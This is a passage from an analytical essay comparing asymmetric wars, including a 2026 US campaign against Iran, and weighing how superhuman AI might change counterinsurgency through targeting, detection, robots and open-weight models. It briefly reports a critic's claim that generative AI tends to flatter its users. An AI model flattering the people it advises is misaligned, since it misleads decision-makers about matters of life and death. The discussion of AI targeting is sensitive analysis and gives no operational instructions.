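If these reports are right, haste and an old database contributed more to the disaster than any fault in the AI. People made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when American planners looking for a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade bombed the Chinese embassy, partly because their databases still gave the embassy's old address. But a rush to produce targets leaves less time to catch such errors. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026)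 that civilian deaths often come from assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies what the military already does.

### The ceasefire, the memorandum and the blockade

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states that host them. Pakistan arranged a two-week ceasefire from 8 April, but talks in Islamabad failed within days. On 13 April the United States began stopping ships travelling to or from Iranian ports. Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz for a day later that month, then closed it again because the American blockade continued.

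On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. It gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate final terms, and the United States lifted its blockade the next day. But the hardest disputes, including the one over the nuclear programme, were still unsettled. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after attacks by both sides, and the blockade resumed on 14 July.

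American forces then bombed targets around the strait every night for about two weeks. On the seventh night, 17 July, they hit surveillance sites, underground weapons stores and naval forces, according to CENTCOM (2026). Trump stopped the strikes on 24 July. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reported that Cooper had recommended this because the strikes had reached the limit of their usefulness and his forces had already hit most of the designated targets.

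O'Connor presents this as running out of targets in all of Iran, but in the original report Cooper was talking only about the targets around the strait. He also said that 20 percent of the targets designated for the first campaign remained, and that striking them was a possible next step. If the 13,000 targets already struck were the other 80 percent, about 3,250 were left.

Cooper's advice still shows a limit of faster targeting. He told Washington that the strikes had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships. But shipping companies and their insurers need to know that a particular tanker will get through, and a few hidden launchers or mines are enough to make them doubt it. By 14 August, after two more attacks, traffic through the strait had almost stopped, according to *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026).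 That day, the United States said it could keep up its blockade indefinitely.

### Tactical success with strategic failure

Many analysts think American forces fought very well for a strategy that could not work. The Jerusalem Post reported that by late March, Cooper claimed to have destroyed 92 percent of the Iranian navy's largest ships, and American aircraft were operating deep inside Iran. But Iran kept its government and its ability to threaten the strait. In *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives*, Turse (2026) concluded in June that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. That judgment seems too harsh on the naval goal, but it is fair for the goals that needed Iran's agreement.

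Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, the targeting systems produced as many valuable targets as possible, as the military wanted, but were not designed to assess whether hitting more targets would win the war.

Arquilla argues that few bombing campaigns against an enemy's homeland have won a war on their own, and counts North Vietnam among the failures. He accepts that 78 days of bombing helped persuade Serbia to withdraw from Kosovo in 1999. But Serbia's leader could give up one province and stay in power. Iran's leaders had heard Trump demand their surrender and call on Iranians to replace them, so they had less reason to think that concessions would save them.

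Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* argues that generative AI is badly suited to strategy because it lacks a robust model of the world, does poorly in situations unlike its past data, and tends to flatter its users. These may be good reasons not to let AI plan a war, but the Iran war is a weak test of the argument because there is no public evidence that AI advice persuaded Trump to start it.

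Even the tactical success is disputed. In May the Washington Post reported a confidential CIA estimate that Iran still had more than three-quarters of its mobile launchers and missile stocks after six weeks of bombing. Cooper told senators that such figures were inaccurate and that Iran's defence industry had shrunk by 90 percent. Both could be partly true, since Iran may have lost its factories but kept most of the missiles it had already hidden. Cooper had acknowledged that Iran could still strike its neighbours, according to Air Force Times' *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says* (2026).

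### Munitions and exposed bases

Duffy rejects the idea that the military did its job and the politicians failed. He argues in the Los Angeles Times that commanders also have to protect and supply their forces, and that they did neither well enough. By late July or August, the United States had used up a large part of several stocks that it could not quickly replace:

| Weapon | Purpose | Share used |
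|---|---|---|
| ATACMS and Precision Strike Missile | Long-range strikes by the Army | Virtually all |
| Tomahawk | Long-range cruise missile strikes | Nearly half |
| Patriot interceptor | Defence against aircraft and missiles | 65% |
| THAAD interceptor | Defence against ballistic missiles | At least 38% |

Drones make the shortage of interceptors worse. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while common estimates for an Iranian Shahed attack drone range from $20,000 to $50,000. Iran can therefore build 80 to 200 drones for the price of one interceptor. American forces try to shoot drones down with cheaper weapons, but those weapons are not always in the right place.

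An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Shuaiba port, Kuwait. The post had no overhead protection or defence against drones, and CBS News reported that leaders there had used the site against advice. Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites by mid-April, according to a Washington Post investigation. The headquarters staff of the Fifth Fleet moved from Bahrain to Florida.

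The Navy's task was to keep the strait usable for friendly ships. Sinking Iran's large warships did not achieve this, because Iran relied mainly on small boats, mines, drones and missiles fired from the shore. Iran only had to make crossing too dangerous for most shipping companies, which it could do without controlling the strait.

Duffy's figures come from press reports rather than official accounts, and he does not mention Cooper's claim in March that Iranian missile and drone attacks dropped sharply after the first day. Even so, Maven could generate targets much faster than factories could make interceptors, and the shortages affected decisions. In July the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, warned Trump that a lack of interceptors could make it hard to protect American forces and allies, according to Axios.

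A better-supplied and better-protected force would have given Trump more options but might not have given him the result he wanted. Iran might still have refused to hand over its uranium, and American forces would still have had to find mines and launchers scattered along a long coast.

### How much AI mattered

The strategy historian O'Brien argues in *AI And War Is Being Oversold Right Now* that the United States lost the war and that AI was not decisive in the American bombing, despite early boasts. O'Brien expects AI and autonomous weapons to dominate warfare eventually, but only after much more investment and planning.

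The evidence for AI's value comes mostly from commanders, who had reasons to praise a system they had paid for. The number of targets struck is not conclusive evidence either. The United States struck an average of about 340 targets a day over 38 days, fewer than the 429 a day that Israel struck in the first five weeks in Gaza. The two campaigns are hard to compare, because Iran is about 4,500 times larger than Gaza and had air defences, and the American figure excludes the thousands of targets that Israel struck in Iran. The pace of bombing also depends on how many aircraft, refuelling tankers and bombs are available. To measure AI's contribution, researchers would need to know how fast the same force would have worked without it, and CENTCOM has published nothing from which they could work this out.

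AI probably saved a great deal of time, but the time saved probably did little to settle the war. O'Brien may therefore be right that AI was not decisive, even if the commanders' claims about speed are true. Arquilla is equally sceptical about AI-aided strategic bombing, but thinks AI is more useful in direct support of troops and ships. In Ukraine, for example, it can guide a drone to its target after jamming has cut the drone's link to its operator.

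### Whether the blockade is working

Trump believes the United States is winning without more bombing or a deal. On 3 December he praised "the best Blockade in Naval history". CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that American forces had turned back 163 ships by the next day. CENTCOM said in November that the blockade had stopped Iran from exporting more than $30 billion of crude oil. The Wall Street Journal reported that about $1 billion worth was still getting past it.

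Iran's economy is in serious trouble. According to AFP's *'Break the blockade'*, the rial fell to a record low of three million to the dollar, and consumer prices in the month to 21 November were 85.8 percent higher than a year earlier. The blockade did not cause all of this, because the rial had already fallen to about 1.4 million by the end of 2025, when its collapse set off the protests that the government later crushed. Bombing and new sanctions have since damaged the economy too, so nobody can attribute the rest of the fall to the blockade alone.

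Hardship does not show that Iran will give in, either. Ahmad Zeidabadi, an international relations expert, told AFP that Iran's threats to break the blockade by force are a sign that the pressure is beginning to have an effect. But on 4 December Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said the strait would stay closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions. Iran's demands include an end to the blockade and to sanctions on its oil. It will discuss its nuclear programme only afterwards, and it refuses to let inspectors visit the damaged nuclear sites while the war continues.

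Iran has also been putting pressure on the United States. Oil prices were more than 30 percent higher than before the war. The Republicans lost the midterm elections on 3 November, and O'Connor reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed. Iran has put pressure on American voters largely through fuel prices, whereas the insurgents Mack described divided an occupying country's public by killing its soldiers.

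The two governments also disagree about what is happening in the strait. CENTCOM says that its escorted lanes are open and that more than 4,000 commercial ships have crossed under its protection in recent months. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* cites tracking data showing 5.4 crossings a day in late November, about 6 percent of the normal 84.8. Trackers miss ships that switch off their transponders, so the real number is probably higher. But before the war, 4,000 crossings took about 47 days, so CENTCOM's own count also implies that traffic is below normal, unless its "recent months" cover less than seven weeks.

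The strait also remained dangerous. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which tracks threats to shipping, counted 17 tankers struck there in November. Iran claims many more hits by mines, but usually gives no evidence.

As of 4 December 2026, the outcome was undecided. A week earlier, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had warned that the "zero hour" for breaking the blockade was approaching, according to Shafaq News' *Tehran rules out Hormuz reopening, rejects US blockade* (2026). Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government. Iran's economic crisis could still force concessions that the bombing did not, and the price of oil could still lead an American president to accept some of Iran's terms.

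## What the cases share and where they differ

Comparing the seven wars shows which of the six explanations fit the defeats but not the victories. Each mark in the table shows how severe a problem was at its worst for the stronger side, even if that side later reduced it.

| War | Unequal stakes | Mismatched strategies | Identification problem | Lost legitimacy | Client's own interests | Aims that need compliance |
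|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Iraq | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Afghanistan | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Malaya | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Sri Lanka | Absent | Absent | Strong | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Gaza | Absent | Partial | Strong | Strong | Absent | Strong |
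| Iran | Strong | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Strong |

Several of these marks are open to dispute:

- Unequal stakes: Britain wanted the income from Malaya's tin and rubber but already planned to leave. Israel regards Iran as a threat to its existence, but the blockade is American, and the United States could survive without winning.
- Mismatched strategies: North Vietnam also fought large conventional battles, and the Islamic State later defended front lines in Iraq, but in both countries guerrillas were the main problem for years. The Tigers used suicide bombers but mostly defended territory. Hamas governed openly but fought from tunnels. American bombs could destroy Iran's ships and factories, but not all of its mines and hidden launchers.
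- Identification problem: The missile that hit the school in Minab struck a wrongly identified building, which is a different problem from telling fighters from their neighbours.
- Lost legitimacy: Tens of thousands of soldiers died for the governments in Saigon and Kabul, but both had weak support in much of the countryside. In Iraq, Malaya and Sri Lanka, one large community accepted the state while many people in another did not. Israel offered Gazans no alternative to Hamas that they might accept. The United States had no replacement government for Iran whose legitimacy could be in doubt.
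- Client's own interests: Malaya's sultans opposed equal citizenship in 1948, but its elected politicians wanted to beat the communists.
- Aims that need compliance: Britain needed Malayan politicians to work together but needed nothing from the communists. Sri Lanka's government could destroy the Tigers without Tamil consent, though a settlement with the Tamils would require it.

### Problems that the winners also had

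The identification problem was severe in both victories, so it cannot explain on its own why the other wars went differently. Britain reduced it by moving half a million people into guarded villages. Sri Lanka's army won without solving it, because the Tigers had nowhere left to retreat. Britain also recovered from its early mistake of using large sweeps, which could not catch guerrillas in the jungle. American troops in Iraq made progress on both problems in 2007 but still did not get the political settlement they wanted. These problems make a war longer and bloodier, which hurts the stronger side most when it has little at stake.

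Legitimacy separates the governments that lasted from those that fell. Most Shiites in Iraq, Malays in Malaya and Sinhalese in Sri Lanka regarded the state as their own, and these states survived even though many other people in them rejected their authority. The governments in Saigon and Kabul had no comparable base of support. But this pattern may be partly circular, because a government's collapse is a reason to think its support was weak. If the Afghan government had survived, historians might now cite its soldiers' deaths as proof of its legitimacy.

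Unequal stakes and the client's own interests fit the three finished American wars well, but they don't explain Gaza, where both sides saw the war as vital and Israel had no client. The need for compliance is the only factor that is severe in all five wars the stronger side has not clearly won and milder in the two it won.

### Foreign armies and local governments

Britain won in Malaya despite being a foreign power. In RAND's *Paths to Victory*, a major power sent forces to help the government in 28 of the wars, and these governments won almost as often as those that fought alone. But insurgents won all 17 wars in which the government or its army was not committed to winning, whether or not a major power sent forces. RAND counted a government or army as uncommitted if it put its leaders' wealth and power first, prolonged the war to keep foreign aid coming, or avoided combat. Part of this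 result follows from the definition, since an army that avoids combat is often already losing.

Another RAND study, *How Insurgencies End* (2010), examined 89 insurgencies and is less favourable to foreign help. Governments did slightly better without outside support than with it, and support almost always made them dependent on the sponsor. However, foreign powers tend to help governments that are already in trouble, which would make the help look less effective than it was. The study also found that democracies in name only won about 15 percent of their decided wars, although this figure rests on very few cases. The governments in Saigon and Kabul arguably both fit that description.

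Of the three governments that the United States supported, Saigon's fell to a conventional invasion, Kabul's fell through mass surrender, and Baghdad's survived the loss of a third of its territory. More supplies might have delayed Saigon's fall, but they would have helped Kabul less because many garrisons there surrendered without using what they had.

Malaya's government took over a war that Britain had nearly won, and Sri Lanka's government never depended on foreign troops. The Palestinian committee that is supposed to govern Gaza still could not enter it. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported on 1 December that Israel had not approved a new Gaza police force either. In Iran, the existing government is the enemy, and no organised rival is ready to replace it. The wars in Gaza and Iran were both unresolved on 4 December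 2026.

### Sanctuary

The weaker side had a refuge in all five wars that the stronger side has not clearly won. Hanoi had its own territory and bases in Laos and Cambodia, the Taliban had Pakistan, and the Islamic State had Syria. Hamas has tunnels, and Iran has a large country that its enemies have bombed but not occupied. By contrast, the Malayan communists' refuge in Thailand was too remote to help them much, and the Sri Lankan navy sank the ships that supplied the Tigers.

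*How Insurgencies End* supports the link between outside help and survival. Among the wars with a clear winner, insurgents with a state sponsor won 67 percent, while those whose sponsor abandoned them completely won 20 percent. Sanctuary in another country improved insurgents' chances only if the host provided it willingly, as Pakistan did. A refuge inside their own country may be just as valuable. Sponsors may abandon insurgents who are already losing, so the loss of support may not have caused all of these defeats.

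*Paths to Victory* finds that the outcomes of wars followed insurgents' tangible support, such as recruits and supplies, more closely than their popular support. Governments won 12 of the 14 wars in which they reduced the insurgents' tangible support but the insurgents kept their popular support. They lost all three wars in which most people supported the government but the insurgents' tangible support continued. The defeat of the Malayan communists fits this pattern. But an army that can cut off its enemy's recruits and information has already achieved much of what it needs to win, and the comparison does not show how a weaker or less popular army could cut them off.

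### Destroying an enemy and getting cooperation

In most of these wars, the stronger side achieved much of what it could by destruction. The United States removed Saddam Hussein and the Taliban from power, and Sri Lanka destroyed the Tigers. Israel destroyed most of Hamas's rockets, and American forces sank most of Iran's large warships. Vietnam was different because the United States needed the enemy's compliance from the start. It never tried to destroy the government in Hanoi, only to make it stop fighting for control of the South.

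In each war, the aims that failed depended on different people's cooperation. In Vietnam, the United States needed Hanoi to leave the South alone and Saigon's leaders to build a state that could survive. In Iraq, it mainly needed Nouri al-Maliki, its own client, to share power with the Sunnis. In Afghanistan, it needed officials to reform and villagers to support them. An essay in The Cipher Brief argues that modern armies can destroy hostile forces much more easily than they can replace the political order behind them. This describes Iraq and Afghanistan well, but Sri Lanka's government did not have to replace a national political order because it already ruled most of the country.

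In Gaza and Iran, cooperation also depends on whether the weaker side believes the stronger side's promises. When Hamas accepted the disarmament roadmap in July 2026, Israel occupied about 64 percent of Gaza, compared with about 53 percent in the ceasefire's first phase. According to The American Conservative's *The Board of Peace’s New Gaza Deal Faces Major Hurdles*, a Hamas negotiator said the group would not start disarming until Israel returned to the first-phase line. Israel refused to withdraw until Hamas disarmed.

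The United States wants Iran to guarantee in writing that it will eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment. Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* quotes Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, who asked in November what use an agreement would be if it was "violated two months later". Greater strength makes a country's threats more believable but can make its promises less believable, because a country that can attack whenever it likes loses little by breaking its word.

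The table shows that these five wars included aims that depended on cooperation, and that such aims are harder to achieve. They are still possible, because force can sometimes win cooperation, as it did when Serbia withdrew from Kosovo in 1999.

### Would more force have won?

Many soldiers and politicians think the stronger side could have won these wars but lacked the will or held back. They may mean that the army needed more troops, fewer restraints or more time, and the evidence for each claim is different.

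RAND's figures give some support to the argument for fighting longer. In *How Insurgencies End*, the median insurgency lasted ten years, and governments were slightly more likely to win the longer a war went on. In *Paths to Victory*, the median government win took 11 years and the median loss just under eight. The American ground war in Vietnam lasted about eight years. But governments close to collapse don't last long enough to fight long wars, so a larger share of the long wars involve governments that were strong enough to survive. The United States also fought in Afghanistan for twenty years without winning.

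In Vietnam, the United States never invaded the North, and its air power helped stop the offensive of 1972. South Vietnam might have survived longer if the bombers had returned in 1975. But bombing also strengthened the Viet Cong in the hamlets, and Hanoi had already accepted losses that would have ended almost any other war. According to the Hoover Institution essay, bombing North Vietnam's infrastructure had limited value because the economy was mostly agricultural. An invasion might have brought China into the war.

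The war in Iraq supports the case for more troops better than the case for more firepower. The Hoover Institution essay argues that American leaders expected technology to make up for small numbers. Commanders without enough troops to protect the population relied on raids, which made the coalition look like an aggressor. As late as September 2004, the defence secretary was still arguing that speed, precision and agility could replace mass. The fall in violence after the 2007 reinforcement supports the criticism, although it also mattered that Sunni groups changed sides. But even with more troops, the United States did not get Maliki to share power.

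A few thousand American troops could probably have held Afghanistan's main cities for some years, but the 100,000 in the country in 2011 had not produced a government that could survive alone. The Soviet Union fought there with far less restraint and also failed. Sullivan tested her model on 122 military interventions by major powers since the Second World War, according to the University of Georgia's *power play*. The model gave the Soviets a 7 percent chance of success, compared with 93 percent for the United States in the 1991 Gulf War. It was right in 80 percent of the conflicts, though fitting past wars is easier than predicting new ones.

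Both victories involved a great deal of force. In Malaya, the government greatly outnumbered the insurgents, and it resettled and deported people on a huge scale. But the violence fell only after three years of harsh methods, as the British improved their intelligence and secured the new villages. Sri Lanka is the strongest case for the objection, since its government refused to stop fighting and accepted enormous civilian losses. Yet several offensives had failed before the Tigers lost their eastern commander and their supply ships.

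Sri Lanka also seems unusual. *Paths to Victory* examined 33 governments that used both collective punishment and escalating repression, and 23 of them lost. Some may have turned to repression because they were already losing, so the figure does not prove that repression caused their defeat. But it makes excessive restraint a poor general explanation for why governments lose.

In Gaza, military pressure probably helped free the hostages. The ceasefire stopped an offensive, but the campaign until then had hardly been restrained. More troops could have held the places Israel had to retake, but Israel would then have had to govern them or let another authority do so.

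In Iran, the United States did not use ground troops, and by Admiral Cooper's count a fifth of the targets designated for the first campaign remained. A renewed offensive was under discussion in November, according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026). Bombing the remaining targets might weaken Iran further, but the earlier bombing had not made Tehran reopen the strait. An invasion might overthrow the government, but the United States would then face the same task as in Iraq, in a country with more than three times Iraq's 2003 population.

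When people say a country lacked the will to win, they often mean that it had less at stake. After the Republicans lost the Senate in November 2026, Vice President JD Vance wrote, "The reason we lost is the war." He challenged the war's supporters to argue that it had been worth losing the Senate. A spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, quoted in Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*, predicted that the cost of the blockade and fatigue among American forces would eventually make Washington leave. A more determined American government could prove him wrong, but it would have to persuade voters that the aim justified the sacrifice.

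### The limits of seven cases

A researcher who knows how each war ended can easily find a pattern in a table this small. A column matches the results of the five finished wars if its problem was severe in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan but not in Malaya or Sri Lanka. If coin tosses decided the marks, any given column would match one time in 32, and at least one of the six would match about one time in six. In the actual table, three columns match: unequal stakes, the client's own interests and the need for compliance. But these three are not independent, because a foreign power with little at stake usually wants a local government to take over. A reader who disagreed with a few of the marks could also arrive at a different pattern.

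More cases do not fully solve this problem. *Paths to Victory* has a scorecard of 15 good and 11 bad practices that correctly sorts all 59 of its main cases into wins and losses. But the researchers recorded nearly 300 factors for each war, so they had many ways to find a set that fitted. Testing the scorecard on later wars would be more convincing. *How Insurgencies End* warns that its findings are correlations and that planners should not use them to predict how a particular war will end.

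The choice of wars also matters. Three of the five finished wars are American failures or partial failures, and both victories involved insurgents who drew mainly on an ethnic minority and had little outside support. None of the seven is a clear victory by a foreign power whose enemy had a secure sanctuary and whose client resisted reform. Such a case would show whether an army can overcome both problems at once. The stronger side might still win in Gaza and Iran. If Hamas disarmed or Iran gave up its uranium under pressure, the need for compliance would no longer separate the victories from the other wars.

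## Military causes of failure that superhuman AI could remove

The stronger side in these wars had four problems that were mainly military: it often could not find the enemy, killed civilians by mistake, lost support at home as its soldiers died, and reacted too late. Much better AI would help with all four, though not equally. No army has fought with superhuman AI, so the evidence comes from weaker systems, past wars and arithmetic.

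### Finding the enemy

Fighters are hard to find partly because they are rare. Suppose 1,000,000 people live in a region and 5,000 of them are fighters. The army has a classifier, a program that sorts people into fighters and civilians, and it is right about 99 percent of each group. It flags 4,950 of the fighters, but it also flags 1 percent of the 995,000 civilians, or 9,950 people, so only about a third of the people it flags are fighters.

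| Fighters found | Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 4,950 | 9,950 | 33% |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 9,950 | 33% |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 4,950 | 995 | 83% |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 4,950 | about 100 | 98% |

Finding every last fighter barely changes the result. Better AI would help mostly by clearing civilians.

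One way to avoid mistaking civilians for fighters is to combine evidence. If phone records and movements each wrongly implicate 1 civilian in 100, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, both will implicate only 1 civilian in 10,000. In practice the errors are often related. A taxi driver who unknowingly carries fighters will call the same numbers and visit the same houses as they do. A good detective could work out why the driver was there, and superhuman AI might do the same for a million people at once.

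Superhuman AI could change the contest for information that Berman and colleagues describe, in which insurgents survive because their neighbours keep quiet. Meserole (2018), in *Wars of None*, suggests that a government with enough cameras, sensors and computing power might not need informers. He points to Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities responded to deadly attacks with facial recognition and mass surveillance.

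A government can install cameras in its own cities more easily than a foreign army can in rural Afghanistan. Egel, Robinson and colleagues (2019) warn in *AI and Irregular Warfare* that data from poorly governed places are likely to be scarce and easy for an enemy to manipulate, so relying on AI there could even hide patterns. Their forecast covered only the following decade, and AI has improved greatly since, but better software does not supply missing data. In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) still call the lack of good data a fundamental limitation in warfare.

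### What accuracy cannot fix

An army trains and tests its classifier on people it has already labelled as fighters or civilians. Suppose it has wrongly labelled 2,000 government clerks in the region as fighters. A program that reproduces the labels as accurately as the one in the table's last row will flag 4,950 fighters, 1,980 clerks and about 100 other civilians. Only 70 percent of those flags are correct, but the army's test will put the figure at almost 99 percent because it uses the same labels.

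Superhuman AI could catch some cases in which people are wrongly labeled as enemies. In Afghanistan, it might have noticed when a militia commander was denouncing mainly his own rivals. But people have to decide whether a clerk who works for Hamas counts as a fighter, and more data will not settle that question.

People also change sides. A perfect list of Iraqi insurgents from 2006 would have included many of the Sons of Iraq, who were guarding neighbourhoods for the Americans a year later. AI could update such a list every day, but some people have not yet decided what they will do next month, and their decision may depend on how the army treats them. Even an accurate strike may be a mistake if the targeted insurgent was about to defect.

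Recruits can replace the dead, but fewer will have joined if the army acts quickly. Suppose 5,000 new fighters join each year in the example region. An army that takes a year to remove the original 4,950 will then face about as many fighters as when it started. If it removes them in a month, it will face fewer than 500. The communists in Vietnam could limit their losses by hiding, which they could not have done against an army that could always find them.

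Better detection could therefore make attrition work against a small insurgency, as it did in Malaya, unless the killing led many more people to join. It would have helped much less in Vietnam, where at least 159,000 men reached fighting age each year. Even with perfect information, the United States would have had to kill or capture an enormous number of people.

### Sparing civilians

AI could prevent some of the mistakes that kill civilians. Software that compared every target with recent satellite images would probably have caught the outdated database entry that reportedly led to the strike on the school in Minab. AI could also recommend using a smaller bomb or waiting until a street was empty.

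The military benefit of sparing civilians would vary. Bombing strengthened the Viet Cong in Vietnamese hamlets, so sparing civilians there might have weakened the insurgency considerably. In Iraq, attacks rose only slightly after coalition forces killed civilians, so avoiding those deaths probably would not have changed the course of the war.

An army can also use better accuracy to attack more often. If 10 percent of strikes hit the wrong person and the army carries out 100 strikes a day, it makes 10 such mistakes a day. If AI halves the error rate but lets the army carry out 400 strikes a day, the army makes 20.

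Identifying a fighter correctly does not protect the people near him either. Abraham's sources described the Israeli army bombing men in their family homes. A better system could have counted the people in each house more accurately, but whether that saved the others there would have depended on how many deaths the commanders were willing to accept.

### Robotic forces and staying power

In the outlasting example, the strong side lasts longer if it loses less each year, and robots could reduce its losses of soldiers almost to zero. Today's drones still need many people. According to *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), the US Air Force needs 210 people, including pilots, intelligence analysts and lawyers, to keep a group of four Reaper drones operating around the clock. Most of these people can work far from the fighting, and AI could take over much of their work.

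The later years of the war in Afghanistan come close to testing whether fewer casualties let the strong side fight longer. American deaths there fell at least twentyfold between 2010 and 2015. In the example, a drop of that size would let the strong side fight for 100 years instead of 5, but the United States left in 2021, partly because it had less at stake by then and saw no end to the war.

But those years were not a test of robots on the ground. American losses were low partly because Afghan soldiers did most of the ground fighting. Robots that could hold a district centre would replace those soldiers. They would not surrender just because the next garrison had, and their owner would know how many there were. They would still need fuel, spare parts and repair crews, as the Afghan air force did. Even so, a robotic garrison might have held Kabul for decades if an American government had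 been willing to pay for it.

Replacing soldiers with robots may raise public support for war less than many people expect. Earlier survey experiments found that people were more willing to support military action when weapons such as drones removed the risk to soldiers, although Walsh and Schulzke, in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, describe the effects as "important but nuanced". McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected that these results were partly misleading, because leaders may choose drones for missions that are especially dangerous for troops. In three new experiments, they led people to believe that the weather had determined whether drones or ground troops would attack. Support was then the same for both. This is a good reason to doubt that drones make the public much more willing to start military action, but it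 is weaker evidence about whether drones help sustain support, since people may view a proposed attack differently from a war that has killed soldiers for years.

Gartzke (2019) argues in *Blood and robots* that wars will last longer and settle less when only one side has robots. A country that risks only machines does not show how much it is willing to sacrifice, so its enemy has reason to think the country might give up if its people started dying. Because factories can replace destroyed robots, the weaker side gains little by fighting them. It will avoid battle and attack leaders, supply lines, allies and civilians instead. As an example of how few deaths can make a country give up, Gartzke cites Somalia, where President Bill Clinton decided to withdraw because 18 Americans had been killed in Mogadishu.

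The argument is theoretical, and attacks on civilians can have the opposite effect. The 11 September attacks made Americans far more willing to fight in Afghanistan. An enemy might also decide that waiting is useless if robots hold the capital for ten years at little cost.

Still, some insurgents have already attacked the equipment behind a government's drones. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) reports that in September 2025 the Azawad Liberation Front, a rebel group in northern Mali, used a small drone to hit the control centre for the army's Turkish-made Bayraktar drones at Tessalit. A robotic army would still have people to protect if it had control stations or repair crews in the country.

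### Reacting too slowly

Insurgents often attack and leave before an army can respond. In 2007 the National Security Agency, which handles American signals intelligence, deployed a system called Real Time Regional Gateway in Iraq to counter roadside bombs. It combined intercepted communications with satellite images, reports from troops and material from raids, and processed them in Iraq. Intelligence that had taken days or weeks to reach troops then took hours or even minutes, according to Grossman and to Goldman, who works for the agency. Violence fell sharply that year, but the surge and the Awakening were under way at the same time, so it is unclear how much the system contributed.

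AI could make analysis almost instant, but it could not remove the travel time. Suppose analysts need two hours to locate a team planting bombs, and a helicopter needs another 40 minutes to get there. Instant analysis would cut the total from 160 minutes to 40. An armed drone already overhead could strike sooner, but an army cannot keep one above every village. Early warning like Raven Sentry's also saves time, if the garrison warned is willing to fight.

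Armies have also been slow to change their methods. The British relied on large sweeps in Malaya for about two years before Briggs arrived, and most American troops in Iraq lived on large bases until 2007. AI that compared thousands of patrol reports might have found within months that small posts in the neighbourhoods worked better. Commanders would still have had to accept the finding. In Vietnam, Westmoreland refused to accept an unwelcome estimate of enemy strength.

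### Munitions, terrain and bunkers

An army with perfect plans still needs weapons to carry them out. During the war with Iran, the United States used up interceptors and long-range missiles much faster than factories could replace them. Choosing better targets would make each missile more useful but would not refill the stocks.

Terrain limits what sensors can detect. Leaves hide a path from an ordinary camera, and earth and rock block most signals from a tunnel. Even in Gaza, which Israel had watched for decades, most of Hamas's tunnels reportedly survived two years of war. An army that knows where a tunnel runs must still send people or robots into it, or drop a bomb heavy enough to reach it. A bunker under a mountain may be too deep for any conventional bomb, however well aimed.

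Superhuman AI could loosen these limits by designing better sensors, cheaper interceptors and robots that fight underground, and by helping to build them faster. But new factories and weapons take time to build, even with an excellent design, and the enemy can use that time to dig deeper tunnels.

### The weaker side's own AI

The weaker side will have AI too. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once people have copied a model, its developer cannot take it back. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They measured this with an index that combines many tests of ability.

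The estimated lag is somewhat longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, as of October 2026, and about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch AI's overall estimate of four months, the real gap would be nearly eight months.

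Even eight months is short compared with the median insurgency in RAND's data, which lasted ten years. Insurgents may not have the servers to run the largest models, but in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. A group with such a model could ask it which habits give the group's fighters away, or how to feed false patterns to the army's sensors.

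Having a similar model would not make the weaker side equal to the stronger one. The stronger side would have more satellites and drones, and enough computers to run many copies of its AI at once. A few months' lead could also matter a great deal if AI were improving very quickly. And developers might stop releasing their most dangerous models.

Drones are already common among insurgents. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state armed groups, including gangs and militias, that had used drones in attacks in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. More than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state groups have been in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), but drones are spreading quickly elsewhere. The Guardian reports that in Colombia, ACLED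 counted 38 drone attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 61 and 333.

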